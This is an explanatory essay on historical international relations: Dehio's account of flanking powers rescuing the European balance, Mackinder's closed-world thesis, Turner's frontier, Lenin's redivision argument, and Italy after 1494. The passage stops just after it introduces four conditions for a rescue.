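# Closed world systems and the loss of outside powers that could restore a balance

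## What outside powers did for the European balance

A closed world system is a group of states that includes every territory and every power that matters. The idea grew out of European history. Between about 1500 and 1945, several rulers and states came close to dominating Europe, and powers at the edge of the continent or beyond it helped defeat each attempt. By 1945 those powers were the leading members of a global system, which has no states outside it. How much the loss of outside powers matters depends on what they had been doing for Europe.

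### The basic terms

A states system is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account when making plans. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, take this definition from the scholars Hedley Bull and Adam Watson and apply it to cases from ancient Assyria to early modern East Asia. In fifteenth-century Italy, for example, Milan could not attack Florence without considering what Venice, Naples and the pope would do. Membership depends more on conduct than on legal status. Kaufman and colleagues count any body that acts independently in dealings between states, especially if it controls armed force, so some tribes and confederacies qualify.

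The political scientist Ernst Haas found eight meanings of "balance of power" in 1953. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, uses two: any distribution of strength among states, and a rough equilibrium in which no state can dominate the rest. Only the second meaning matters for the question of outside powers. The diplomats at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 sought this kind of balance when they resized the main powers so that each could hold the others in check.

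Such an equilibrium prevents hegemony. The word can also mean an economic lead, in production and finance, and Levy (1985) remarks in *Theories of General War* that its many users rarely define it precisely. Kaufman and colleagues define it as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. Napoleon, for example, left the kings of Bavaria and Saxony on their thrones, but both sent troops to Russia in 1812 because he wanted them there. Hegemony in this sense is a matter of degree, since a state can have it over two weak neighbours or over a continent. The extreme case is universal empire, in which one state rules all or nearly all of a system.

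A state that fears a coming hegemon can join it or resist it, and resisting is called balancing. A state balances internally when it resists alone, as the United States did in the 1970s when it funded research to keep a lead in quality while the Soviet Union caught up in numbers of nuclear weapons. It balances externally when it forms alliances. In his last two major wars, Louis XIV of France faced a coalition of nearly all the European great powers and, as Levy notes, found no major ally of his own.

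Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, as Mussolini did in June 1940 when he declared war on a France that Germany had all but beaten. How common it appears depends partly on how it is defined. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) brought the term into the field, used it to mean joining the stronger coalition. Stephen Walt narrowed it to siding with the source of danger, and found it much rarer than balancing. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt looked only at states under threat and so left out those that join a winner for a share of the spoils. It is a good objection. Schweller points out that Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain were all allied to Napoleon at some point during his rise, which one would not expect if states reliably united against the strongest.

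Every state gains when somebody stops a hegemon, even the states that did not help, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. The states nearest the hegemon cannot ignore it, but they may decide that submitting is safer than fighting a war they expect to lose. A balance that rests on neighbours alone therefore looks fragile. A power with a secure base and its own motive for resisting would help these neighbours greatly.

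### The six European bids

The German historian Ludwig Dehio (1888–1963) built his account of modern Europe around outside powers. Here, an outside power is one beyond a system or at its edge that draws on resources the system's members cannot reach. Those on the edge of Europe, such as Britain and Russia, are flanking powers, and the strength they could bring in is an external reserve. *Ludwig Dehio* (1988), a federalist journal's introduction to one of his essays, quotes his summary that the coalitions won because each time they had "new weights, taken from the fringes of Europe and from the world beyond" to put on their side of the balance. Levy identifies six bids for dominance in Dehio's work.

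| Bidder | Outside or flanking powers against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles V, Habsburg emperor (1519–56) | Ottoman Empire, in alliance with France from 1536 | Charles abdicated; his lands went to separate Spanish and Austrian branches |
| Philip II of Spain (1556–98) | England | The Armada failed in 1588; the northern Netherlands stayed out of Spanish hands |
| Louis XIV of France (1643–1715) | England (Britain from 1707) | France remained a great power but did not master Europe |
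| Napoleon (1799–1815) | Britain, Russia | Defeat in 1814 and again in 1815 |
| Germany under William II (1914–18) | Britain, Russia until 1917, United States from 1917 | Defeat; Treaty of Versailles |
| Germany under Hitler (1939–45) | Britain, Soviet Union and United States from 1941 | Defeat, occupation and division |

This list is one historian's selection, and others choose differently. It omits the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), although Levy says nearly all realists, who explain politics between states by power and security, would call that war a struggle over the European balance from 1635 at the latest. Arnold Toynbee treated the Second World War as a supplement to the First.

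The outside powers, Britain and Russia, were also partly inside the European system, and they joined its peace conferences and alliances as other states did. Dehio writes that the First World War was the first time Europe proved unable to master such a threat by its own efforts, which makes sense only if Britain and Russia count as part of Europe. They differed from the other powers in the source of their strength, which was overseas trade and territory for Britain and the Eurasian interior for Russia.

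Levy reports Dehio's thesis in a strong form, that hegemony failed *only* because an outside power stepped in. Six cases cannot show that, because Dutch, Austrian and Prussian armies did much of the fighting in several of these wars, and we cannot know how the wars would have ended without the British subsidy or the Russian winter. The weaker claim, that power within Europe and power worldwide moved in relation to each other, has some quantitative support. Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, tested several of Dehio's generalisations for the years 1494 to 1945, using data on armies and navies. Peaks in the concentration of power within Europe alternated with peaks in its concentration worldwide. Global power became concentrated again partly in response to the threat from a rising continental challenger, so the outside reserve was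 to some extent a product of that threat.

### Force, room and refuge

Military rescue is the most visible help that can come from the world outside a system, but people who worry about losing that outside world also have other benefits in mind. It can provide a reserve of force, an outlet for expansion and discontent, and a place of refuge and comparison. This is a working division rather than a standard one, and it is used here because arguments about the three are easily confused.

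A reserve of force is strength that a would-be hegemon cannot seize or cut off before its owner uses it. The owner must be able to reach the fight and must prefer a balance to a conquest of its own. Water shields an offshore power from attack and limits what it can take from others, so it tends to favor the status quo, as Defense Priorities argues.

European states seem to have feared a dominant sea power less than a dominant land power. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states frequently combined against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When sea power was more concentrated, states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers'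 land. If that is right, a continental coalition could call in Britain without much fear that Britain would dominate it instead. Calling in Russia was riskier, because Russia kept taking land on Europe's eastern edge while it helped to maintain the balance.

An outlet lets states expand other than at each other's expense and gives people who cannot bear conditions at home somewhere to go. Dehio observes that before 1914 other empires had far more colonial friction with Britain than Germany did. Yet the German challenge ended in a world war, which he attributes to Germany wanting to change the whole order rather than gain some particular territory. States can settle quarrels over particular territories by bargaining, as long as there is territory to bargain with. Britain and France settled several of theirs in 1904, when France accepted Britain's position in Egypt and Britain gave France a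 free hand in Morocco. The territory that served as an outlet was always somebody's country, and neither the Egyptians nor the Moroccans had any say in this agreement.

Tens of millions of Europeans emigrated overseas in the century before 1914, though it is hard to say how much political discontent went with them. An overseas outlet does not necessarily protect a balance of power. American silver, for example, helped pay for Philip II's armies.

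The third service, providing refuge and an example of a different way to govern, needs no army. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, well over a hundred thousand French Protestants left for the Dutch Republic, England, Prussia and other places that accepted them. Those who stayed could still look abroad for a comparison. Voltaire spent more than two years in England in the 1720s and wrote a book praising its toleration and its government, in plain contrast with France. The Paris high court ordered the hangman to burn it. A foreign country that does things differently shows that other arrangements are possible, and a ruler has trouble suppressing that evidence while the country exists.

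But the Dutch Republic and England both belonged to the European system. A refuge must be beyond the ruler's reach, but it can be inside the system. Any system with several independent states can provide some refuge if people or books can cross the borders. A reserve of force requires much more, because it must be strong enough to turn a general war and be based where the hegemon cannot reach it. The world could run out of room while it still had such a reserve, and refuges could remain after the reserve was gone. The claim that the world became a closed space around 1900, which the British geographer Halford Mackinder made famous, is largely about room, while Dehio's claim about 1945 is largely about the reserve.

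### Closure as a matter of degree

A closed system is one that covers all the territory and all the powers that matter. Few systems have been fully closed. Even Rome, the usual example of an empire that conquered its whole world, had the Parthian Empire to its east, Germanic tribes to its north and the Picts beyond its frontier in Britain. To handle such cases, Kaufman and colleagues classify a system by what prevails over most of it, and closure should be judged the same way.

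Closure comes in degrees mainly because new powers can enter a system in more than one way. Some may come from beyond its borders. When an empire expands, it puts pressure on peoples that had not concerned it before, which gives them a reason to organise themselves as states, sometimes by copying the empire. Expansion therefore tends to create new opponents at the edge of the system. Alternatively, a group already inside the system's borders may grow until the others have to take it into account, which Kaufman and colleagues call entering the system functionally. Both are forms of system expansion, but only growth from within remains possible once there is no territory left outside the system.

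Growth inside a system can produce a new counterweight, a new hegemon, or first one and then the other, as Prussia shows. Around 1600 its core, Brandenburg, was a German principality of modest power. By 1763 Prussia had survived a war against France, Austria and Russia together, and every government in Europe had to take it into account. Its rise added no new land to the European system. Prussia later fought in the coalition that brought Napoleon down, and a century after that the Germany it had created made its own bid for dominance.

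A system can also be more closed in practice than it looks on the map, because an outside power may decline to act. After 1919 the United States was strong enough to uphold the European settlement but withdrew from it, while revolution and the peace had pushed Russia out. For twenty years nobody could count on either power to restore the balance. Dehio thought the patched-up European order that remained had no natural counterweight to Germany.

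### Where the main views part

There are three competing views of what closure does. The first is that it sharpens conflict, because shocks that once dissipated in open space now travel round the system and come back. The second is that it leads to a single ruler, because nobody is left to stop the last winner. The third is that a closed system can balance itself, because its members have enough motive to do so and new powers keep growing among them. Waltz's argument fits the third view. He held that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate." The political scientist Robert Gilpin looked at the same history and concluded that in every known civilisation the recurrent pattern was for one state to unify the system under its own empire.

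Much of the disagreement is about how outside powers behaved. Their disappearance is a serious loss if they usually restored a balance, as in Europe, but it may be a relief if they were as likely to conquer in other state systems. Another disagreement is whether growth inside a system can replace an outside power, since a would-be hegemon can see a neighbour rising and can reach it. It also remains unclear whether artificial intelligence changes either answer, by making one state or company too powerful for all its rivals combined to check or by giving weaker ones a new way to grow.

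## The claim that the world became a closed political space around 1900

*The Geographical Pivot of History* (Mackinder, 1904), a lecture given to the Royal Geographical Society in London in January 1904, is the best-known statement that the world had become a closed political space. Mackinder called the previous four centuries the Columbian epoch, after Columbus, and expected historians to say that it ended soon after 1900. Explorers had almost completed the outline map of the world. Missionaries, conquerors, farmers and miners had followed so closely behind them that hardly any land remained for a state to claim, except by war.

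### Mackinder's closed political system

During the Columbian epoch Europe had expanded "against almost negligible resistances". Medieval Europe, by contrast, had been enclosed by desert to the south, an unknown ocean to the west, ice and forest to the north and mounted nomads to the east. Mackinder believed that Europeans would now "again have to deal with a closed political system", this time one that covered the whole world.

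The comparison with medieval Europe is a little awkward because the system of 1904 had no outsiders. Both lacked anywhere to expand, but outsiders hemmed medieval Europe in, and Mackinder thought that the need to resist them had done much to form its nations.

Mackinder argued that a closed world would change the effects of what he called an "explosion of social forces". He did not define the phrase, but it could include a war, a revolution or a sudden wave of emigration. While the system was open, the force of such an event spread outwards into territory whose inhabitants could not send it back. Once organised states and their colonies filled that territory, the societies there would react, and their reaction would travel back to where the trouble began, breaking the weakest political and economic structures along the way. Mackinder compared a shell that lands in an earthwork, which absorbs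 the blast, with one that lands inside a building or a ship and shatters its rigid walls.

Fifteen years later, in *Democratic Ideals and Reality* (1919), Mackinder illustrated this closed political space with the 1883 eruption of the volcano Krakatoa. Air waves from the eruption spread over the globe, met at the opposite point and came back.

Mackinder's mechanism combines the end of unclaimed land with the growth of trade, finance and telegraph links between distant places, though either could happen without the other. Shocks already travelled far when there was still plenty of land to claim. A banking panic that began in New York in August 1857 reached Liverpool, London and Hamburg before the end of the year, when European states held very little of the African interior. The spread of shocks seems to depend mainly on the links between places. A lack of unclaimed land may make the shocks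 worse by leaving fewer places to send the unemployed or the discontented, but Mackinder offered no evidence that separates the two causes.

### Railways and the Eurasian pivot

States that cannot add land have to compete over how well they use the land they have. Mackinder thought statesmen were half aware of this and were turning from territorial expansion to "the struggle for relative efficiency". With the map complete, a geographer could also consider the whole world at once and ask which positions were strongest.

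His answer was the interior of Europe and Asia, about nine million square miles that ships could not enter because no useful river there runs to an open ocean. For a thousand years, nomads on horseback had ridden out of this region to attack the settled countries around it. The sea route round the Cape of Good Hope then gave Europeans greater mobility than the horsemen had, and let them press on Asia from behind.

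Mackinder believed railways were moving the advantage back to the land. A merchant sending goods by sea paid to have them handled four times, at the factory, the export wharf, the import wharf and the inland warehouse, whereas a railway truck could run straight from factory to warehouse. Russia could already send trains 6,000 miles from its western border to Vladivostok, and it kept an army in Manchuria at the end of that line. Mackinder admitted that the line was "single and precarious" but expected railways to cover all of Asia early in the twentieth century.

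He called this interior the pivot region and Russia the pivot state. He feared that the pivot state would expand to the coasts of Eurasia and use the continent's resources to build a fleet, and that "the empire of the world would then be in sight". An alliance between Germany and Russia might bring this about. The lecture is one of many forecasts of a world state, though Mackinder meant his as a warning.

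This part of the argument depends less on closure than it first appears to. A German-Russian alliance with a great fleet would have been dangerous whether or not anyone could still claim land in Africa. Closure is relevant mostly because overseas expansion was ending just as railways opened up the large undeveloped territory that Russia already owned.

Leopold Amery, who shared most of Mackinder's views on empire, raised a different doubt in the discussion after the lecture. The geographer Kearns (2013), in *Beyond the Legacy of Mackinder*, recounts that Amery expected aircraft to make much of this geography unimportant. Amery argued that the peoples with industrial power and "the power of invention and of science" would defeat the rest, whether they lived in the middle of a continent or on an island. This was a better guess about the twentieth century than Mackinder's about railways. Mackinder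 still has defenders. Sloan (2026), in *Democratic Ideals and Reality*, an article named after Mackinder's 1919 book, values him for explaining how changes in transport and weapons alter the importance of particular places.

### Turner's frontier and Lenin's redivision

Eleven years earlier, the American historian Turner had announced a smaller closure in his 1893 lecture *The Significance of the Frontier in American History*. He began with a bulletin from the 1890 census. Until 1880 the United States had a frontier of settlement, which the census drew where the population fell below two people per square mile. By 1890 scattered settlements had broken up the unsettled area so much that officials could no longer draw a line.

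Turner thought that free land explained most of what was distinctive about the United States. Each move west returned settlers to simple conditions, where they had to build their institutions afresh. A family that could get a farm cheaply did not depend on a landlord or an employer, and Turner held that this economic independence brought political power. He gave the example of New York's constitutional convention of 1821, where the western part of the state forced a wider franchise. He also called the frontier "a gate of escape from the bondage of the past". But he blamed it for lax business morals and for the practice of giving government jobs to party supporters.

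The link between the frontier and democracy is weaker than Turner made it sound. Russia also had a moving frontier, but it remained an autocracy throughout its expansion across Siberia and the nineteenth-century migration of its peasants south onto the steppe, both of which Mackinder describes. Cheap land may strengthen self-government where it already exists, but it evidently does not create it.

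The Russian revolutionary Lenin (1916), in *Imperialism, The Highest Stage of Capitalism*, gave closure a different meaning, in which a government could gain colonies only by taking them from another owner. European powers held about one-tenth of Africa in 1876, when governments could still acquire colonies by what Lenin called "free grabbing", and nine-tenths by 1900. He therefore expected an especially intense struggle to divide the world again.

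Uneven growth drives that struggle. Powers agree on a division based on their strength at the time, but that strength later changes. Lenin observed that fifty years earlier, German capitalism had been insignificant beside Britain's. With no unclaimed land left to compensate it, a country that outgrows its share will eventually try to take what it wants by force. Agreements among the powers are therefore only truces between wars. Lenin thought this pattern would last as long as capitalism did, because large banks and industrial combines needed places to invest and sell.

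Lenin's main opponent was the German Marxist Karl Kautsky, who believed that capital could expand better through peaceful trade. Kautsky noted that British trade with Egypt, which Britain had occupied, grew more slowly between 1872 and 1912 than British foreign trade as a whole, and he saw no reason to think the occupation had helped. Lenin replied that between 1889 and 1908 German exports rose by 92 per cent to countries that depended on German loans and by 87 per cent to countries that did not. He conceded that his figures were far from complete. Even if they were complete, a gap of five percentage points over nineteen years would be weak evidence that a power needs dependencies to trade.

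### An outlet lost and a reserve kept

Mackinder, Turner and Lenin each described the loss of a different kind of outlet. For Mackinder it was space that could absorb a shock, for Turner it was cheap land that gave people independence and a way out, and for Lenin it was unowned territory where a rising power could grow without attacking its rivals. None of them argued that the world had lost its external reserve of powers that could restore a balance.

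Mackinder plainly thought that outside powers could still restore a balance. He described Britain, Canada, the United States, South Africa, Australia and Japan as a ring of bases that no Eurasian land power could reach. France, Italy, Egypt, India and Korea would serve as bridgeheads, where "outside navies" could land and supply armies. The pivot powers would then have to spend money on soldiers that they wanted to spend on ships. Wellington had done something similar on a small scale in the Peninsular War, fighting Napoleon's armies from a base near Lisbon that the British navy could supply.

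By Mackinder's own account, the world could be closed to expansion and still have powers in reserve that could restore a balance. The American role in both world wars supported his view.

The size of such a reserve also depended on how its owners organised themselves. *Greater Britain or Greater Synthesis?* (Deudney, 2001) explains that Mackinder wanted to unite Britain and its settler colonies in one federation, while the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that Britain would become part of a larger Anglo-American union. Both men looked overseas for strength, and neither arrangement required unclaimed land.

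### Kearns on the politics of closed space

Kearns (1984), in *Closed space and political practice*, asked why Turner and Mackinder found the idea of a closed world so useful. Part of his answer is that arguments in the late nineteenth century gained authority by sounding like evolutionary biology. A writer who treated a society as an organism that needs space, and claimed that all the space was taken, could then argue that societies must struggle for survival.

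Kearns also argues that the theories rested on three "essentially contestable" terms that people could define to suit their politics: the influence of the environment, the force that drives historical progress, and the recent change that marks a break with the past. Turner, for example, saw the environment as a wilderness that turned Europeans into Americans, while Mackinder saw it as what had separated humanity into races and then given them a place to fight.

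Their political conclusions differed just as much. Turner supported the middle-class reformers of the Progressive movement and argued that laws and ideals would have to protect democracy now that free land could not. After 1903, Mackinder campaigned for tariffs that favoured trade within the British Empire, because he thought a protected market would support a larger population and so a stronger state. The British scholar and politician James Bryce also started from the premise that political space had closed, and used it to argue against political imperialism and for national self-determination.

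The political motive does not by itself make the premise false, but Kearns thinks both men announced the end of open space too early. He grants that settlement had reached the American west coast by 1890 and that European states had divided up most of the world by 1900, at least on paper. Yet settlers took up more land after 1890 than before it under the Homestead Act, the 1862 law that gave farms to people who would work them. European emigration also continued. Immigration to the United States peaked in 1907, and the war and then the quota laws of 1921 and 1924 cut it down, so legislation largely ended this opportunity for people who wanted to leave Europe.

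Kearns's later work is about how governments use the idea of a closed world. If an event anywhere can harm a country, its government can claim a national interest in intervening anywhere. Kearns cites Mackinder's attempt in 1920 to persuade the British government to invade Bolshevik Russia, on the grounds that Bolshevism would spread like a prairie fire until it threatened British rule in India. In 1919, Arthur Balfour had complained in cabinet that the gateways of India which Britain had to guard were "getting further and further from India". The French geographer Elisée Reclus agreed that the world had become one society, but he concluded that rich countries had duties to distant people whose lives they had already changed.

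Kearns (2010), in *Geography, geopolitics and Empire*, adds that Mackinder was finding geographers a new purpose, serving the empire, to replace the exploration they had lost. That is a fair reason to read him warily, but it doesn't test the mechanism itself. Bryce and Mackinder drew opposite policies from the same premise, which suggests that closure alone gives little guidance on policy.

### The people who already lived there

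Turner wrote of "free land", and Mackinder of "vacant lands" overseas in which Europeans had created new Europes. Turner knew that people already lived on such land, since he wrote that each of the successive United States frontiers he listed "was won by a series of Indian wars".

The objection is substantive because it changes the account of where the shocks went. Thirteen days before Mackinder's lecture, the Herero people of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rose against German rule. German troops killed tens of thousands of them over the next few years. The force of European expansion that Mackinder thought open space absorbed fell, in this case, on the Herero. Resistance was sometimes effective. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and the Italian prime minister resigned within days. Mackinder expected that kind of rebound only in a closed world.

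A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that "open" can mean that the inhabitants, whatever their numbers, were too weakly armed or organised to keep European states out. Mackinder's test was how much resistance Europeans met, and Turner expressly included Indian country in his frontier belt. The features of Mackinder's work that Sloan defends, which concern transport and weapons, also do not depend on the land being empty.

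This reply keeps the mechanism but redefines the outlet as a gap in power between societies. Such a gap can close even if no one claims more land, once the weaker side gets rifles, officers and a government that can raise taxes. It can also reopen. A state that became powerful enough relative to its neighbours could treat their land as Europeans had treated Africa, and the world would have an outlet again.

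### The world wars, decolonisation and trade

Mackinder thought the First World War confirmed the claim. In *Democratic Ideals and Reality* he wrote that every considerable state was bound to enter the war if it lasted long enough, ultimately because every event echoed round the world. But Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands stayed out. Earlier wars had also spread widely. Britain and France fought the Seven Years' War (1756–63) in North America, the Caribbean, West Africa and India, when Europeans had hardly entered the interiors of most continents.

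One problem with Lenin's account of the First World War is that the powers were still settling colonial disputes by negotiation. In 1911 Germany accepted part of the French Congo in return for leaving Morocco to France. Britain and Germany agreed terms over the railway to Baghdad in June 1914, weeks before they went to war over a crisis that began in the Balkans. The lack of unclaimed territory may have made such agreements harder to reach, but it did not prevent them.

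The Second World War fits Mackinder's argument better. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Hitler wanted eastern Europe for German settlers. All three governments complained that they had come late to the division of the world. The idea of closed space may have encouraged them. Tinline (2019), in *The father of geopolitics*, writes that Mackinder's theories influenced Hitler, and The American Spectator's *Mackinder's 'Pivot Paper' Still Relevant 120 Years Later* traces this influence through Karl Haushofer and other German writers who took up Mackinder in the 1920s. Some scholars probably go too far in blaming him for Hitler's pursuit of *Lebensraum*, or living space, since the German geographer Friedrich Ratzel was using the term before 1904. Still, leaders who were convinced that land was scarce went to war to get it, so the war is evidence about their belief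 at least as much as about the scarcity.

After 1945 the European empires broke up, and most of their territory passed to the people who lived there. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Lenin had expected territory to pass from one imperial owner to another, but the imperial powers lost nearly all their colonies without fighting each other for replacements.

Decolonisation gives Mackinder some of his best evidence. The war in Algeria brought down the French Fourth Republic in 1958, and in 1974 Portuguese officers, tired of fighting in Africa, overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon. In both cases a conflict overseas broke a weak political structure at home, much as he had said it would. But Portugal had held parts of Africa for centuries. Africans could now sustain a long war against it, which is consistent with the idea that the outlet had been a gap in power.

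The strongest evidence against the idea that growing states need more territory comes from the countries that had gone to war for it. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria. West Germany had little more than half of Germany's 1937 territory and had to house millions of Germans expelled from farther east. Yet by about 1970 these two countries had the largest economies after the two superpowers. Neither seems to have needed a colonial frontier, although Hans Morgenthau, the American theorist of power politics, still counted its disappearance among the weaknesses of the post-war balance of power.

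Kautsky's view of trade therefore looks much better than it did in 1916. Lenin was right that the relative strength of the powers would keep changing, as Japan's recovery shows. But no great powers have fought a war to redivide the world since 1945, though nuclear weapons may explain that as well as trade does. Japan and West Germany also grew under American military protection, with access to the American market and to oil shipped across seas the American navy patrolled. They could do without more land partly because the United States, a much stronger state, kept the trade routes open and did not use its control of them to cut off its partners' supplies.

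## The claim that Europe's rescuers absorbed the European system by 1945

Mackinder's closed world still had strong states overseas that could come to Europe's aid. Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe lost this source of help by relying on it. Each time outside powers saved the continent from a conqueror, they came out of the war stronger. By 1945 they were so much stronger than the states they had saved that they took over the European system.

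Dehio, who worked in the Prussian state archives between the wars, published this argument in German in 1948, partly as a criticism of other German historians. Thompson explains that Dehio felt they had misread their country's position, especially before 1914, and so had contributed to Germany's defeat in both world wars.

### How each rescue enlarged the rescuers

Each of the four chapters of *Equilibrio o egemonia*, the Italian edition of Dehio's book, takes its title from a failed bid for hegemony by Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon or Hitler. All four bids failed through much the same sequence of events.

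The process starts when the strongest state on the continent begins to beat its neighbours, whether or not it is aiming at hegemony. Dehio thought that Germany's leaders before 1914 wanted their country to become one of the few world powers. But they could not put their full strength into a contest with Britain at sea until they were secure on land, so they invaded Belgium and France and ended up fighting for mastery of Europe anyway.

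The threatened states then form a coalition. In a 1951 lecture reprinted in *Ludwig Dehio*, Dehio remarks that this seems to be the only time the nations of Europe can hold together. He did not think their unity was enough to win. The coalition succeeds because the flanking powers join it. In *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, Rasler and Thompson describe a division of labour in which the eastern power supplied soldiers and the western power supplied sea power, which rested on its trade between Europe, Asia and America. A bidder facing both had to fight on two fronts until its resources ran out.

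By 1807 Napoleon had beaten Austria, Prussia and Russia, and the tsar had become his ally. He could not invade Britain, so he tried to ruin it by closing Europe's ports to British goods. The embargo hurt Russia, which stopped enforcing it at the end of 1810. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 and lost most of his army there. Prussia and Austria then changed sides, and the enlarged coalition, which Britain helped fund, reached Paris in 1814.

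The peace restored a balance and rewarded the flanking powers. Britain kept the Cape of Good Hope, Ceylon and Malta. Russia kept Finland, which it had taken from Sweden during the wars, and gained most of Napoleon's Polish duchy. Austria and Prussia also gained land, but only in the middle of Europe, where their neighbours hemmed them in.

Majocchi (2011), in *La agonía del sistema europeo de los estados y los primeros proyectos*, describes the growth of the flanking powers as a harmful consequence of the continent keeping its separate sovereign states. In Dehio's account, these powers wanted to stop any continental state from achieving hegemony so that they could go on expanding elsewhere. From the early eighteenth century they also competed with each other, mostly between the great European wars.

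Some of the rescuers' growth did not come from rescuing Europe. Russian explorers had reached the Pacific by 1639, well before Russia joined any coalition against a European hegemon. The United States grew through immigration, cheap land and industry, and by 1913 it made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, before it had taken part in any European rescue. European wars did sometimes help it. Napoleon sold Louisiana in 1803 because he was about to fight Britain again and could not defend the territory, and the sale roughly doubled the size of the United States. A safer claim is that the wars kept every continental power roughly within its old borders while states on the edge of the European system kept growing.

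Rescuers did not necessarily stay at the top either. Rasler and Thompson note that Britain entered the wars against Louis XIV as the junior partner of the Dutch and came out as the senior one, and that the United States overtook Britain in the same way during the world wars. Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, reports political scientist George Modelski's related argument that winning coalitions break up and one of the former partners becomes the next challenger. France, for example, had backed the Dutch against Spain before Louis XIV attacked the Dutch. Britain had been a rescuer in five of Dehio's six cases, counting England's part against Philip II, but by 1945 it was among the states that others had to rescue.

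### Why 1917 to 1919 was the warning

Around 1900, few Europeans expected to need rescuing. In *Dall'anarchia alla governance in Europa*, Preda (2021) describes the European system of these years as at its height but on the edge of rapid decline, and cites several defeats, including Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905.

Many German historians thought their country could now do for the world what earlier coalitions had done for Europe. They saw Britain as the hegemon because it controlled the seas, and they expected Germany to lead the resistance. Otto Hintze, one of the most distinguished, hoped other peoples living under British naval supremacy would decide to throw it off.

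No such alliance formed. Dehio thought the comparison left out the flanking powers, and Germany had none to call on against Britain. Levy and Thompson found that states rarely combined against the leading sea power, which suggests the plan was poor from the start.

In the First World War, Britain and Russia were for the first time not enough to restore the balance. Russia collapsed in 1917, and the United States, a state entirely outside Europe, had to make up the difference. Dehio believed the Americans had a sound reason of their own to fight, since a single power in control of Europe might have threatened territories overseas. But within a few years many Americans had come to believe that propaganda and profiteering had drawn them in. The Germans learned even less from the war, blaming their defeat on treason at home and avoidable mistakes, and remained confident that better leaders could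 win next time.

At the peace conference President Wilson proposed a worldwide league of nations to replace the old system of armed sovereign states. Dehio admired the idea but called it fantastic. The American Senate rejected the treaty. France had given up stronger terms in return for a promise of British and American help against another German attack, and that promise lapsed too. France then tried on its own to hold Germany down, and in 1923 it sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district.

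American loans made the calmer years after 1924 possible. When the depression came, Dehio writes, "America withdrew across the sea a second time", which left Germany free to act. By then American decisions about lending and tariffs, made mostly for domestic reasons, could determine whether Europe stayed at peace.

Holborn, in *Der Zusammenbruch des Europäischen Staatensystems*, places the collapse in the First World War and holds that the Second destroyed what statesmen had failed to rebuild. Morgenthau (1975) notes that American isolationism and the strength of the French army in the 1920s hid the collapse for a while, and that the United States went on behaving like a second-rank power. There is still good reason to prefer Dehio's later date. A European state came very close to mastering the continent in 1940, so the old contest was evidently not over.

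### The reversal of 1945

Germany's second bid to dominate Europe threatened both the Soviet Union and the United States, forcing them to put their differences aside. Their armies met at Torgau, on the Elbe in central Germany, on 25 April 1945.

Dehio pictures what happened next as a pair of scales, with Europe on one side and the world powers on the other. The European side was now so light that it "shot upwards", and the conflict between the outside powers decided events in Europe. Germany and the continent split roughly along the line where the armies had stopped. Dehio thought the rivalry between Russia and the English-speaking powers had been developing since the eighteenth century but could become a struggle for the world only once the struggle for Europe had ended.

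In western Europe, being "absorbed" meant losing the ability to settle large questions without the superpowers. Britain and France kept their governments and, for a few years, most of their colonies. But when they invaded Egypt in 1956 to take back the Suez Canal, the American government made them withdraw within weeks, largely by refusing to support the pound. Dehio had already complained that European policy was growing "parasitical" under American protection. He did not believe that Europe's separate states could form a third force between the two superpowers, and he wanted them to unite.

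Europe's old outside powers had become the main rivals in the new system. If one of them defeated the other, no comparable state would be left to restore a balance.

### What happened to Italy after 1494

Italy had a similar experience on a smaller scale. After the Peace of Lodi in 1454, Milan, Venice, Florence, Naples and the Papal States kept up an uneasy balance for forty years. In *Der Zusammenbruch der Pentarchie in Italien im diplomatischen Spiegel (1494-1500)*, a dissertation on the Italian envoys of the period, Petzi (2007) attributes its survival to the absence of foreign attack. Tilly (1994) writes that the city-states' rulers had been "free to cut each other's throats" for a century without much interference.

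In 1494 Milan, one of the five, encouraged an outsider to intervene. Ludovico Sforza, who governed Milan, felt threatened by Naples and urged Charles VIII of France to press an old claim to the Neapolitan throne. Charles marched down the peninsula and entered Naples early the next year. His success alarmed Sforza, who joined Venice, the pope, Spain and the emperor Maximilian in a league against Charles, who then returned to France.

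At that point outside help appeared to have worked, but the outsiders came back. France took Milan in 1499, this time as an ally of Venice, and Spain had all of Naples by 1504. After decades of war between the French kings and the Habsburgs, the peace of 1559 left Spain in control of both Milan and Naples. In the 1520s Venice had hoped to hold the balance between France and Charles V, but it would not commit its troops to battle, which badly weakened the coalitions against Charles. Venice nevertheless kept its independence while the rest of Italy was losing it. Dehio calls the city "insular", and its lagoon protected it roughly as the Channel protected England.

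Italy is an imperfect model for Europe's later history. No Italian state was about to conquer the others in 1494, and Sforza was using France in a local quarrel. The kings of France and Spain also wanted Italian land, as invited outsiders elsewhere often did, whereas Britain wanted little land on the European continent. This difference may explain why outsiders took over Italy in about two generations, while the European system lasted four and a half centuries.

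The Italian and European systems each had a larger system around them. Rasler and Thompson treat the French invasion of 1494 as the first bid for dominance in Europe, so the same event ended the Italian balance and began the European one. Preda writes that the European system grafted itself onto the Italian one and took over its aim of restraining sovereign states. Most Italians came under Spanish rule or influence, but Spain still had to contend with France, England and the Ottomans. Western Europeans were in a somewhat similar position after 1945, since the United States and the Soviet Union each limited what the other could do.

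After the Italian balance of power failed, a European one replaced it, and a global one took over when that failed too. No larger system of states surrounds the global system, so if the global balance fails, no wider one can replace it.

### Four conditions for a rescue

Dehio's account implies four conditions for a successful rescue, though he did not list them. A power can meet three of them and still be unable to help.

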